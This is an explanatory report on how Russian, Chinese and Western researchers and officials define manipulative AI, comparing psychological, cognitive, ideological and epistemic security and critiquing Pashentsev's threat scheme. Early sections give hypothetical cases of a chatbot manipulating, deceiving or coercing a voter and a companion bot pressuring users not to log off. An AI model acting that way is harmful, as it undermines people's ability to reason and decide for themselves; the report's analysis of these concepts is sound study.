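# Psychological Security and Epistemic Security: How States Define Manipulative AI

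## What the terms mean and who uses them

Artificial intelligence systems can hold a conversation, write a news story and imitate a face or a voice, and governments of very different kinds agree that people can use them to manipulate others. China, India and Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a British summit on AI in November 2023 and warns of AI's "capability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content", as the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade reported. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, came out in February 2026 with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It lists influence and manipulation among the malicious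 uses of AI, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes.

Agreement goes little further than that. The Bletchley wording concerns the manipulation of content, which is fairly easy to define in a case like a forged video. The manipulation of a person is much harder to define. Suppose a chatbot, over weeks of friendly talk, convinces a young user that the government is corrupt. A philosopher would ask how the chatbot did it. An official who guards the ruling party's ideology would ask what the user now believes, and might object even if everything the chatbot said was true. A military analyst would ask whether a foreign state ran the chatbot, and a researcher worried about public debate would ask whether citizens can still find out if the government is corrupt.

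### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), starts from this sense and divides persuasion by method. Rational persuasion gives the target facts and reasons, is open about its goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. The study defines deception as manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. It excludes coercion from persuasion because coercion forcibly narrows the target's choices.

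A chatbot answering a voter's question about a pension reform uses rational persuasion if it sets out the costs and benefits with figures the voter can check. It manipulates the voter if it has learned that the voter's mother died poor and brings up her death each time the voter hesitates, even if everything it says is true. It deceives the voter if it invents a figure for the cost of the reform, and it coerces the voter if it threatens to publish the voter's private messages unless the voter opposes the reform.

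Other researchers divide these terms differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents that influence one another, distinguishes only persuasion, deception and coercion. It treats deception as a separate process from persuasion, one that gives the target false premises and requires different skills, such as spotting what the target cannot check. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in chatbots, describes manipulation and persuasion as overlapping. It emphasizes concealment most, and says the influencer often hides the intention or exploits emotional weakness. The choice of categories affects what a rule would cover. A rule against false statements would prohibit the invented pension figure but still allow the chatbot to keep bringing up the dead mother.

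Sources also differ on how much the results of manipulation matter. Akbulut and colleagues count two kinds of harm. In their account, manipulation always causes process harm, because it disregards the target's ability to deliberate, but it causes outcome harm only if the target's beliefs or behaviour change to the target's own detriment. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues expressly leave aside whether rational persuasion can also do harm. That is reasonable for people who test chatbots, but a government that wants to protect a set of beliefs has to address the question, because a sound argument may damage those beliefs more than a trick does.

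Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each kind of account covers some things a chatbot might do but not others.

If manipulation had to bypass reason completely, the term would cover only techniques such as subliminal messages and hypnosis, whose power people probably greatly overestimate. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have an influential looser definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers a chatbot with secret instructions from an advertiser, but not nagging and guilt trips that people notice, such as a companion chatbot begging its user every night not to log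 off. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would make it too broad, since it would then include graphic warnings on cigarette packets.

Those who define manipulation as trickery say that a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a groundless fear or undeserved guilt. Their standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who stokes Othello's jealousy. They disagree about who decides what is faulty. If the influencer decides, a propagandist who sincerely believes the message is not manipulating anyone. If the standard is objective, someone must decide which beliefs are correct and which emotions are fitting, and a government may be too willing to do so.

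Pressure accounts place manipulation between reasoning with someone and forcing them. For example, a doctor who makes it clear that refusing a drug will cause displeasure has neither convinced nor coerced the patient. These accounts cover the begging companion but not the invented figure, so several philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, reviews such combinations, finds none adequate, and raises the suspicion that no definition can capture manipulation.

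### What makes influence a security matter

*Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) points out that manipulation is a form of power, since it gets people to do what they were not at first inclined to do. But a manipulative chatbot is not necessarily a threat to national security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the leading scholars of the Copenhagen School of international relations, argued in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) that an issue becomes a security issue when someone successfully presents it as one, a process they call securitisation.

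According to E-IR's introductory text *Securitisation Theory*, securitisation begins when someone with enough standing, usually a politician or an official, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable and that delay would be fatal. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim and supports measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver in which the call for "urgent and exceptional measures" is also essential. The theory directs attention to what officials gain by using the label, whether or not the danger is real. That gain can be large, since the same chatbot may be a matter for the consumer protection office in one country and for the security service in another.

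A security policy's referent object is the thing it is supposed to protect. In military affairs this is normally the state, but Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also allowed for others, such as a people's identity or an ecosystem. Williams observes in *Security Studies* that without a referent object there can be no threat, because there is nothing to secure. For AI persuasion, the candidates include a person's mind, the public as a whole, a ruling party's ideology and the process by which a society sorts true from false.

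In 1997 the political scientist David Baldwin defined security as a low probability of damage to values that one already holds. He wanted anyone who used the word to specify whose security they meant and which values. To compare policies, people would also need to know how much security each policy is meant to provide, against what threats, by what means and with what sacrifices. His examples of values include autonomy and psychological well-being, so the idea that security might extend to the mind is not unique to Russia or China.

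Definitions of harmful influence by AI differ mainly in how they answer four questions: what the harm is, whom it injures, who inflicts it, and what remedy follows. The answers depend on one another. If the referent object (the thing to be protected) is a person's ability to decide, a censor who withholds true information from that person does the same general kind of harm as a manipulator, but if it is the public's loyalty to an ideology, the censor may be doing no harm at all. The remedy also depends on who inflicts the harm, since a law against foreign agents is little use against a domestic company whose chatbot flatters its customers to keep them talking.

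### Who uses which term

The use of "psychological security" as a term for a problem with AI comes mainly from one Russian-led network of researchers. Its coordinator, Evgeny Pashentsev, is a professor at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian foreign ministry, according to his Lesehits author page, *Evgeny Pashentsev*. In *Malicious use of artificial intelligence and challenges to psychological security in China*, Pashentsev, Blekanov and colleagues (2024) define national psychological security as the protection of individuals, groups and the whole population from negative psychological influence. They date the network to 2019, when it began to bring together researchers from seven countries. They study the "malicious use of AI", meaning intentional antisocial action with AI, and sort the resulting threats into three levels. The lowest level includes spreading false images of AI itself.

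The network has since produced *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023), with contributors from 11 countries, and a 2024 report on the BRICS group of emerging economies by ten researchers from three countries. Pashentsev writes in the Russian International Affairs Council's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security* that Russian and Vietnamese state bodies jointly funded an earlier project on Northeast Asia. The term therefore has users outside Russia, but Pashentsev and colleagues concede that it is "almost never found in Chinese official and academic sources", and say the same of "malicious use of AI".

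They give no count of Chinese texts to support this, but the admission is credible because it goes against their interest as promoters of the term, and one of the four is a researcher in Shanghai. Their claim that Chinese interest is now growing is less well supported. Their sources for the first Chinese publications on the subject are a Chinese regulation on synthetic media and a Russian news item about phishing.

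Chinese military authors write instead about "cognitive" operations and confrontation. Yang Kunshe of the Academy of Military Sciences, whom Pashentsev and colleagues cite, regards the cognitive domain as where a military advantage turns into a political victory. The defensive side is "cognitive security", which means protecting a population's perceptions and beliefs from outside interference. Chinese officials also use "ideological security" to mean protecting the ruling party's ideology and the public's adherence to it.

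Russian officials usually use the adjective "information-psychological" for influence on minds, as opposed to attacks on computers, as Pynnöniemi shows in *Information-psychological warfare in Russian security strategy*. "Psychological security" is less central to their vocabulary. In 2011 the Russian defence ministry defined information war as a confrontation between states that includes "massive brainwashing of the population". The wording came from a 2009 agreement of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body that includes Russia and China. The two governments therefore had a common text on mass psychological influence well before Pashentsev's network existed, whatever terms their scholars now prefer.

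"Epistemic security" comes from Western researchers and think tanks. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a society's ability to protect the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. Western lawmakers seldom use the phrase. They legislate on manipulation, which usually harms a person making a decision, and on foreign interference, which harms a country. The European Union combines the two in "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI), its term for coordinated, intentional and manipulative behaviour by foreign actors in another society's information space.

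Views differ within each of the three blocs that use these vocabularies. Pynnöniemi notes that the official line has critics in Russia and that her chapter does not cover them fully. She quotes a study from a Russian state research institute that blames the large number of Russian definitions on the ambiguity of the American term "information warfare" and the difficulty of translating it. Chinese regulators' 2023 rules on synthetic media deal with false news and labels, a much more ordinary concern than the generals' battle for cognition. In the West, Google's researchers count manipulation as harmful in itself, while EU legislators set a threshold of significant harm.

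Pashentsev's post at the Diplomatic Academy places him close to the foreign ministry and is some evidence that the ministry finds his work acceptable, but it does not show that the government has adopted his ideas. Evidence of that would have to come from laws, doctrines and diplomatic texts.

### Timeline, 2000 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Russia adopts an information security doctrine | Pynnöniemi |
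| 2009 | Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation conclude an agreement on information security | Pynnöniemi |
| 2011 | The Russian defence ministry issues its *Conceptual Views* on the armed forces in information space | Pynnöniemi |
| 2019 | Researchers found the international group on malicious use of AI and psychological security | Pashentsev and colleagues |
| 2019 | China announces rules on AI-made fake news in online video and audio | Pashentsev and colleagues |
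| October 2020 | British researchers publish their report on epistemic security | Seger and colleagues |
| March 2022 | China's provisions on recommendation algorithms take effect | Pashentsev and colleagues |
| January 2023 | China's provisions on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, take effect | Pashentsev and colleagues |
| June 2023 | Palgrave Macmillan publishes the psychological security handbook | *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* |
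| November 2023 | Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration | Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade |
| April 2024 | Pashentsev's network publishes its report on the BRICS countries | Russian International Affairs Council |
| 2024 | The European Union adopts the AI Act | Akbulut and colleagues |
| 2025 | The European Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI | Akbulut and colleagues |
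| February 2026 | The second International AI Safety Report appears | PR Newswire |

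## Psychological security in Russian security studies

### From psychology to state doctrine

Russian psychologists were writing about psychological security more than twenty years before Pashentsev's network applied the term to AI. Bazarkina and Pashentsev (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security*, cite a 1995 work by Roshchin and Sosnin and a 1998 work by Grachev. They also cite the American psychologist Abraham Maslow, who believed that people look for security once they have met their basic physical needs. Maslow used "security" to mean protection, stability and confidence about the future, much of which depends on how a person feels.

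Grachev defined psychological security as the protection of the "individual, group and public psyche" from information that causes "dysfunctional social processes". A person deceived by propaganda may feel safe, so under this definition someone else has to judge whether the protection is working. Grachev also measured harm by its effects on society, so a true report that sets off a riot would seem to count as harmful.

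Similar wording entered state policy two years later. The Information Security Doctrine of the Russian Federation (2000), which President Vladimir Putin approved that September, lists threats to "individual, group and public consciousness". The phrase may have been common at the time, so the drafters had not necessarily read Grachev. The doctrine defines information security as the protection of four national interests in the information sphere: citizens' rights together with Russia's moral values and patriotic traditions, getting the state's account of its policies to audiences at home and abroad, a domestic information industry, and the safety of data and networks. It therefore covers mass culture that celebrates violence, which a Western information security officer would not consider part of the job, as well as attacks on password systems.

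The doctrine of 2000 identifies domestic as well as foreign threats. Its list of threats to rights and consciousness has thirteen entries, the first of which is that Russian state bodies may adopt rules that infringe citizens' rights. The list also includes excessive restrictions on access to "socially necessary information", and it ends with information manipulation, which covers concealment as well as disinformation. Under this wording, an official who hid the scale of an epidemic would be engaging in manipulation. But the drafters also complained of "insufficient state control" over the information market and of foreign media pushing out Russian ones. A government could therefore cite the document to justify either loosening or tightening its control over information.

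Darczewska (2015), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, a study for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, describes the doctrine as a source of concepts for Russian officials and writers on the subject. She argues that Russian doctrine on information warfare serves to justify the Kremlin's policies by persuading Russians that the West is attacking them. She identifies the illegal use of special means to influence consciousness as the main domestic threat in the 2000 text. However, that is the fifth of thirteen entries, and starting there leaves out the entries about the state. Her argument fits the military documents better, since Russia's military doctrine of the same year already listed hostile "informational-psychological" activity among the external threats.

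Putin approved a new Information Security Doctrine in December 2016. According to Digital Watch's *Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (2016), it lists foreign "information-technical influence" on infrastructure alongside "information-psychological influence" that destabilises politics and society. It also cites biased foreign reporting as a problem, and its defence section calls for action against psychological influence that undermines historical and patriotic traditions. The doctrine still includes citizens' rights to information and privacy, but in Digital Watch's summary the threats come from foreign states, foreign media, criminals and various organisations, and no longer from Russian lawmakers.

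Russian military vocabulary similarly implies that Russia is the side under attack. Pynnöniemi explains that the phrase usually translated as "information warfare" is closer to "information counter-struggle". She adds that Russian authors write at length about Western operations but seldom about Russia's own. In 2018 a commission of Russia's upper house of parliament counted creating a negative image of Russia in foreign media as a form of interference. The later literature on AI treats bad publicity for Russian and Chinese technology in much the same way.

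### From persons to the system of states

Pashentsev's network defines national psychological security as protection from "negative psychological influences", a definition it took from a 2013 work by the Russian author Barishpolets. The definition leaves open what makes an influence negative. Google DeepMind's researchers ask whether the influencer bypassed the target's reasoning. Barishpolets sets no such condition, so a lie, an insult and an unwelcome fact could all count as negative if they did enough harm.

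Bazarkina and Pashentsev found no existing definition of *international* psychological security, so in 2019 they defined it as the protection of international relations from negative information and psychological influences. These include efforts by states and other actors to destabilise the international situation for competitive advantage, "even through the physical elimination of the enemy". Pashentsev repeated the definition with small changes in the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024), where it refers to protecting the "international relations system".

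A system of states has no mind of its own, so anyone who wants to influence it psychologically has to work on the minds of leaders, soldiers or voters. The definition, however, measures the harm by what happens between states. If a companion chatbot drove a lonely teenager to despair, that would be a failure of national psychological security as Barishpolets defines it, because he includes individual citizens, but it would not harm the system of states. The 2019 article gives the example of a forged video in which the Israeli prime minister announces plans to seize the Al-Aqsa mosque. Such a video might start a war even if it did little lasting harm to any one viewer.

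Because the definition focuses on stability, honesty matters less. A foreign broadcaster that exposed real corruption to weaken a rival government would fit the definition about as well as a forger would. Bazarkina and Pashentsev also consider a wide range of means. They include economic sanctions in their account of psychological pressure because the countries that impose them want to wear down the target's will to resist as well as its finances.

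The Russian scholars Kefeli and Yusupov have proposed dividing the field into psychological operations, which break an enemy's will, and cognitive ones, which destroy a person's whole view of the world. Pashentsev, Blekanov and Chernobrivchenko (2023) mention this proposal in *Personal Data Protection in Russia and the Risks of Malicious Use*, but prefer to study the combined effect on will and consciousness.

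### Three levels of threat

In 2019 Bazarkina and Pashentsev listed threats to international psychological security, including hijacked transport systems, deepfakes and bots that push a topic up the public agenda. They also listed "prognostic weapons", their term for predictions from large data sets that let one side steer events against another's interests. All of these threats involve someone using an AI system, but Pashentsev's three-level scheme, from about 2020, added a type that doesn't require anyone to use AI. He set the scheme out at length in the Palgrave handbook, whose 23 contributors deal with malicious influence on the mind and, through it, on politics, the economy and culture. The BRICS report then applied the scheme to ten countries, with a chapter on each.

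At the first level, someone deliberately distorts what AI is or will do, for the benefit of an "antisocial" group. The distortion can exaggerate either AI's dangers or its promise. One of the BRICS report's examples is horror stories in which robots soon take everyone's job. Pashentsev and colleagues, in their paper on China, describe speculators who talk up an AI product to set off a stock market boom. The harm comes from how people react, such as by rejecting a useful technology or investing savings that they lose when the boom ends.

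Second-level attackers use AI for a purpose other than psychological effect. For example, they might seize the AI system that controls a large city's traffic and cause crashes. The resulting panic may help them later, but their purpose was to cause the crashes. The theft of personal data and the misuse of drones also belong to this level.

At the third level, psychological damage is the main purpose. Pashentsev ranks this level highest, even though he accepts that threats at the other levels could be catastrophic, to the point of a world war. He argues that an attacker who could reliably control an enemy's mind would need the other methods only as support. Soviet military theorists had worked on something similar, called "reflexive control", since the 1960s. Pynnöniemi describes it as one side feeding the other reasons that lead it to choose, apparently freely, the decision the first side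 wants.

The network's examples for this level are much more modest. In May 2023, police in the Chinese province of Gansu detained a man who had used ChatGPT to write a false report that a train had killed nine road workers. Twenty-one accounts on the platform Baidu posted the story, which drew 15,000 views. Pashentsev and colleagues place the case at the third level, but they also say that the man wanted money. The psychological effect was a by-product, so under a strict reading of the scheme the case belongs at the second level.

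Pashentsev has also written about "AI Yoon," an avatar from South Korea's 2022 presidential election. Yoon Suk-yeol's campaign built this digital double of the candidate, which answered voters' questions in salty language and joked about his past scandals. Seven million people visited the website where it appeared. Pashentsev worries that such an avatar could fix in people's minds, consciously and subconsciously, qualities the real politician lacks. A good campaign poster raises the same concern on a smaller scale. It is hard to call the avatar deceptive about who is speaking, because the campaign did not hide that it was artificial.

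Pashentsev's argument that much worse may come relies partly on an analogy with chemistry. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reversed the goal of a drug-discovery system so that it searched for the most toxic substances it could find. In under six hours it listed 40,000. He suspects that someone could use the same inversion to find the best ways of harming the public mind. One weakness of the analogy is that the chemists' program could search so quickly because it had a score for toxicity, and nobody has an equally good score for damage to public consciousness. An attacker could measure clicks or sales instead, but neither measures that damage.

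In a 2024 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Pashentsev lists nine advantages that AI gives to people waging psychological warfare. He judges that six already exist, including the volume of material, the speed of producing it and the use of data for prediction. He says nobody has yet put into practice two others, the credibility of what AI produces and its intellectual and emotional force. These two would matter most to the person reading the message. He thinks the ninth, a higher level of thinking through general AI or the merging of humans with machines, would need scientific breakthroughs.

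One campaign can combine all three levels. In the paper on China, the speculators who have inflated an AI company's shares go on to attack critical infrastructure, then use AI to run a large psychological campaign that worsens the resulting panic. A power cut and a forged announcement about it can do more harm together than apart. The network fairly points out that most research studies deepfakes, bots and cyberattacks separately, which would miss this combined effect.

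The scheme is harder to apply when the attackers' motive is unknown, because the classification depends on that motive and investigators may never establish it. The BRICS report puts a terrorist drone attack at the second level, and moves it to the third if the terrorists add a broad information campaign. But terrorists usually attack civilians to frighten a much larger number of people, so fear is arguably the main purpose even without an information campaign.

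The network also sometimes makes claims without evidence. Pashentsev and colleagues write that large actors are "undoubtedly" hiding campaigns of psychological influence behind the flood of AI-made content in China. They accept that specific facts may come out only much later, but say this does not make such campaigns any less likely. That may be true of secret operations in general, but by this reasoning, a failure to find any campaigns could never count against the claim.

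### The expert surveys and the Fox News study

Pashentsev (2021) published the first of two expert surveys in *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with 19 participants from ten countries. In the second, in December 2022, 25 experts from 12 countries answered questions about which malicious uses of AI most threaten international psychological security, how dangerous these uses were then and would be by 2030, and what governments could do about them, together or alone. The second survey particularly emphasized Northeast Asia, the subject of the project that Russian and Vietnamese state bodies funded.

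Surveys of this kind are useful for collecting ideas about risks that have not yet materialised, but they cannot show how common an attack is or how much damage it does. Twenty-five people are too few to represent expert opinion in 12 countries, and Pashentsev describes the survey as "targeted", meaning the organisers chose whom to ask. He presents the results in openly political terms, beginning with the statement that NATO's "aggressive advance to the East" provoked the war in Ukraine. The experts may still be right, but the surveys are evidence only of what a selected group feared.

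Pashentsev and colleagues tried to measure the tone of articles about artificial intelligence from the American channel Fox News. They collected 496 articles covering 1 March 2022 to 28 February 2023. A general search for artificial intelligence gave 117 articles, and three searches that added a country gave 219 for the United States, 143 for China and 17 for Japan. The language model RoBERTa rated 86% of the articles as negative and 14% as neutral, which leaves practically none as positive. The negative share was above 80% for every country.

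The near absence of positive articles is a reason to check the sentiment model first. ChatGPT came out during the period, and it would be odd if hardly any of the coverage had been even mildly enthusiastic. The paper cites an accuracy of up to 94.6% for RoBERTa, but that figure refers to the original model's results on various language tasks and is little evidence of how well it classifies news stories about AI. A more basic problem is that the first level requires deliberate distortion, and tone doesn't show whether a journalist distorted anything. A story about a cyberattack contains alarming words even if every fact in it is correct.

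Even a perfect measure of tone would not have shown an attack on China, because coverage of AI in the United States was also more than 80% negative. The study also did not compare AI with any other subject. If Fox News coverage of crime and trade is just as negative, its negative coverage of AI needs no special explanation. The figures do not show whether coverage of AI in China was more negative than coverage of AI in the United States. With 86% negative overall and more than 80% in each group, the share for China could be anything from just over 80% to 100%. The Japanese figure comes from 17 articles, so one article moves it by about six percentage points.

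The paper attributes the negative tone to the social harms of AI, real problems in developing it, prejudice among Americans and an unprepared ruling class. It argues that if American AI gets such bad press, coverage of China, the country's main rival, can't be expected to be kinder. This explanation of the numbers is fairly restrained and sensible, and it doesn't depend on there being a campaign against China.

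They base their accusation of extreme bias on more than thirty articles about China from a period ending in May 2023. The headlines they quote are hostile. In one, a commentator warns that AI will threaten humanity far more if China masters it first. But many of the headlines report what a named politician said, and several oppose a pause in American AI research because China would gain from it. Those articles favour developing AI, at least in the United States. The authors admit that nobody can generalise from Fox News to all the leading American media, but earlier in the same paper they assert that a false negative image of Chinese AI is "the norm for mainstream media". Supporting that assertion would require checking the articles' claims against the facts, and doing so for more than one channel.

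### When criticism counts as an attack

The main objection to the first level is that it allows a government to treat its critics as attackers. The strongest support for this objection comes from the network's own examples. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2019, the financier George Soros said that open societies faced "mortal danger" from authoritarian governments with advanced technology. He called China the strongest of these governments in AI and its president, Xi Jinping, the most dangerous opponent of people who believe in an open society. Pashentsev and colleagues write that this accusation "can well be considered" a first-level threat. They do not identify a false statement in the speech or show that Soros knew it to be false. Their first-level threats also include attempts to make buyers doubt the quality or safety of Chinese AI products, a description that could cover an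 honest product review.

The paper on Russia gives a domestic example, the Moscow metro's face recognition payment system, which fewer than 2% of Muscovites had signed up for after eighteen months of full operation. Pashentsev and colleagues attribute part of the distrust to "opponents of technological progress and human rights activists", who say such systems exist to give the government and companies control over citizens. The researchers call this "a vivid example of the first-level threat", because it delays technology and increases distrust of the government. They also warn that criminals could steal biometric data for blackmail, and say that using personal data to develop AI violates several principles of data protection law, including Russian law. They therefore share much of the activists' worry, but differ from them in that the activists suspect the state.

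The network's texts do contain a reply. The first level requires deliberate distortion, so it excludes honest critics, even mistaken ones. It covers hype as well as alarm, so a ministry that deliberately exaggerated what its AI could do would fall under it just as a scaremonger would. Someone who applied the definition strictly could therefore use it against a government. Pashentsev also lists "corrupt state institutions" among the antisocial circles that use AI maliciously, alongside criminals and "egoistic interest groups". And the paper on China warns Beijing that excessive control could harm its AI industry and the country's wider development.

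The authors do not apply it that strictly. In the metro case, they treat the effects of the criticism, slower adoption and less trust, as if they were evidence of bad faith. The offenders the two papers name at the first level are all critics, while the people who spread hype remain hypothetical. Warnings and horror stories are also harder to tell apart than the scheme suggests. In his 2024 article, Pashentsev himself warns that companies may use AI to replace workers on a mass scale without creating other jobs, which could provoke "new Luddite" movements. The malicious story about robots differs from his warning mostly in saying "soon" and "all".

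The BRICS report quotes a survey by KPMG and the University of Queensland in which 56 to 75% of people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI systems, against 16% in Finland. It attributes Western distrust to a general loss of faith in institutions and regards it as creating favourable conditions for first-level threats. But it also quotes an August 2023 Pew survey in which Americans who had heard a lot about AI were more worried than those who had heard less. Of those who had heard a lot, 47% were more concerned than excited and 15% were more excited than concerned. They may have heard many distorted stories, or they may have become better informed. A government cannot determine which from a survey of attitudes or from the number of people who distrust its technology.

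### Scholars, the state and recent work

Both information security doctrines predate the three-level scheme, so neither can have taken it from Pashentsev. The scholars' politics also differ somewhat from the state's. The 2000 doctrine spreads the blame among foreign states, criminals and Russia's own state bodies, while the 2016 doctrine puts more weight on foreign states and media. Pashentsev is hostile to NATO, but in the BRICS report he also blames a "very narrow circle" of the superrich seeking to redistribute the world's assets, and he writes that crises within a society make it easier to manipulate.

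The remedies differ accordingly. The 2000 doctrine calls for stronger state media, and the 2016 doctrine calls for psychological defence. Pashentsev and colleagues accept legal and technical measures, but they hold that the general condition for defeating malicious AI is "socially oriented development", including better education. They also suggest using genetics and merging human and machine intelligence to make people harder to manipulate, which goes further than anything in either doctrine.

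State institutions support the group's work, which has lately moved towards "strategic communication", roughly the planned use of messages to advance a state's or an organisation's goals. Pashentsev heads a project on the strategic communication of the BRICS countries, which has a Russian Science Foundation grant for 2025 to 2027. In December 2025 he chaired the programme committee of a conference session on AI in strategic communication. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Communication of the BRICS Countries* (2025), from the Diplomatic Academy of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia, lists the session's 18 talks. Bazarkina spoke about malicious AI in political struggles, and Pashentsev about the combined effects of AI on the BRICS countries. One talk had "psychological security" in its title, and it was given by a master's student discussing the Colombian economy. The three speakers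 from Chinese institutions announced talks on AI cooperation and AI risks, and none used the term in a title.

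## Cognitive and ideological security in China

The two main Chinese concepts are cognitive security, which protects people's perceptions, and ideological security, which protects the Communist Party's ideology. Chinese authors usually discuss cognitive security in connection with deepfakes, social media bots and recommendation algorithms. A forged video of a run on a bank would threaten cognitive security even if it changed no viewer's politics. An accurate history of the party's mistakes would deceive nobody but would still threaten ideological security.

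### Two concepts in one doctrine

Both terms belong to the "holistic national security concept", a doctrine that Xi Jinping set out in 2014. It extends national security beyond defence to fields such as culture, society and the internet. It also ranks kinds of security, with the security of the people as its purpose, political security as its root and economic security as its foundation. In practice, political security means the survival of the party-led political system. A Chinese preprint, *Prevention and Control of Information Fog from the Perspective of Overall National Security Concept*, starts from these three elements and argues that AI has made "information fog" cheaper to produce and more harmful in every field the doctrine covers.

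Ideology comes under political security. In *The Logic of AI's Influence on Political Security and Its Risk Governance*, Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan say that AI could endanger a state's ideology, its political system and its sovereignty over its networks. They expect AI to make some groups of users feel more distant from the mainstream ideology. They attribute this partly to a failure of gatekeeping, and they want people to check what algorithms recommend. A video app could cause this kind of harm without any foreign enemy being involved, if it stopped showing political education to users because they found it dull.

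Cognitive security has a less settled place. Zeng Huafeng of China's National University of Defense Technology coined the term "national cognitive security" in 2013, according to Darbey (2024) in *China and Cognitive Warfare*, a paper for an Indian defence institute. But Naganuma of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies notes in *Characteristics of the Cognitive Domain Operations Envisaged by the Chinese People's Liberation Army* that China's 2019 defence white paper did not mention cognitive operations. Military authors wrote about them increasingly often in the following years. In 2023, Guo Yonghu and Zhang Hanyu of Jilin University's School of Marxism urged Beijing to move cognitive warfare to the forefront of its security strategy, which suggests it was not there yet. Crain translated their article as *America's Cognitive Warfare Against China*. He and Li (2026), of a police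 university, complain in *Intelligent Competition in the Cognitive Domain* that research on the subject is still fragmented.

Authors also connect cognitive and ideological security in different ways. Zeng Huafeng sees a firm ideology as protection for people's cognition. His advice on cognitive security begins with strengthening the nation's ideals and guarding against "historical nihilism", the party's name for accounts of history that undermine its own. Guo and Zhang argue that foreign powers manipulate people's cognition to damage their ideology. Under both views, officials who set out to protect people's cognition will end up policing their ideology as well, and vice versa.

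### Two versions of cognitive security

Meng Haohan and Lan Peixuan, also of the National University of Defense Technology, wrote about cognitive security in early 2023. According to Darbey, they define it as protecting the "social cognition" of the Chinese population against forces that try to interfere with it and control it through AI, including deepfakes, bots and precisely targeted algorithms. Darbey relies on a 2024 article in a Chinese academic newspaper, so the wording may not be exactly Meng and Lan's. The definition requires an attacker, and the victim is the Chinese population as a whole. In keeping with this definition, the remedies are an ideological line of defence that protects both the establishment and the citizens, an information firewall, and more promotion of China's own account of events.

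Huang, Zheng and Shang (2023) take a more technical approach in *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety*. They divide the mind of a person or group into a belief domain, a doubt domain and an unknown domain. For example, someone who has never heard of an object knows nothing about its colour, someone who has heard that it is red may doubt it, and someone who has seen it is convinced. If that last person then learns that a red lamp may have been shining on the object, the belief moves back into doubt. In their model, an attacker publishes carefully prepared information to move an opponent's beliefs between these domains, while a defender tries to work out what the attacker intends.

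Huang and colleagues list nine threats from AI, including deepfakes, disinformation and targeted manipulation, which Meng and Lan also identify. They add biased training data, reliance on AI that weakens critical thinking, and a decline in people's ability to decide for themselves. Several of these threats can arise without an attacker. A student who relies on a Chinese chatbot instead of thinking has a cognitive security problem by Huang and colleagues' account, but not under Meng and Lan's definition. Huang and colleagues also trace part of the problem to shortcuts in the human brain, which produce biases that others can exploit. They propose engineering remedies inspired by biological mimicry.

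One weakness of the three-domain model is that it tracks whether someone believes a proposition but not whether the proposition is true. In the model, the warning about the red lamp does the same thing as a propagandist's lie, even though the warning is useful to the person who receives it. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues worry that people can no longer tell truth from falsehood online, and they doubt that being open-minded still helps people think clearly. But much of the paper is about winning a contest in which each side tries to see through the other while hiding its own intentions behind "information fog". A side that deliberately spreads this fog is doing to others what cognitive security is meant to prevent at home.

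### From data to disorder

Chinese authors give much the same account of how AI could turn information into unrest, starting with data collection. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, warned in *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) that AI can collect people's needs, preferences and habits, and even infer mainstream public opinion at a given time. The same systems then sort users into types and give each type material to suit it. This deepens "information cocoons", in which people seldom see anything they do not already like. Huang and colleagues expect the process to go further as people hand over perception, understanding, learning and finally decisions to a "digital brain". At that last stage, they write, the digital brain can follow human thinking closely enough to make fine adjustments to it.

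An attacker can then supply the content. TC260 describes bots that become able to set the agenda on social media. *The Impact of Generative AI on International Security* (Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, 2025) adds that generative AI lets messages evolve quickly and pollutes the information environment for a long time. In *Cognitive-Domain Confrontation in the Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, Chu Zhaofeng and Zhu Pengjin (2024) describe how they think both sides in that war have led people to believe their content. Each side mass-produces selected information and uses echo chambers to make it look as if many sources confirm it. Emotional and moral appeals attach the audience to the message, and international authorities then make it seem legitimate.

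According to Guo and Zhang, the attack ends with people acting on their changed beliefs. They say the attacker sows doubt, polarises opinion and radicalises groups until those groups turn against a once united society. Guo and Zhang accuse the United States of trying to start a "colour revolution" in China. The term refers to popular uprisings like those that toppled governments in Georgia and Ukraine in the 2000s.

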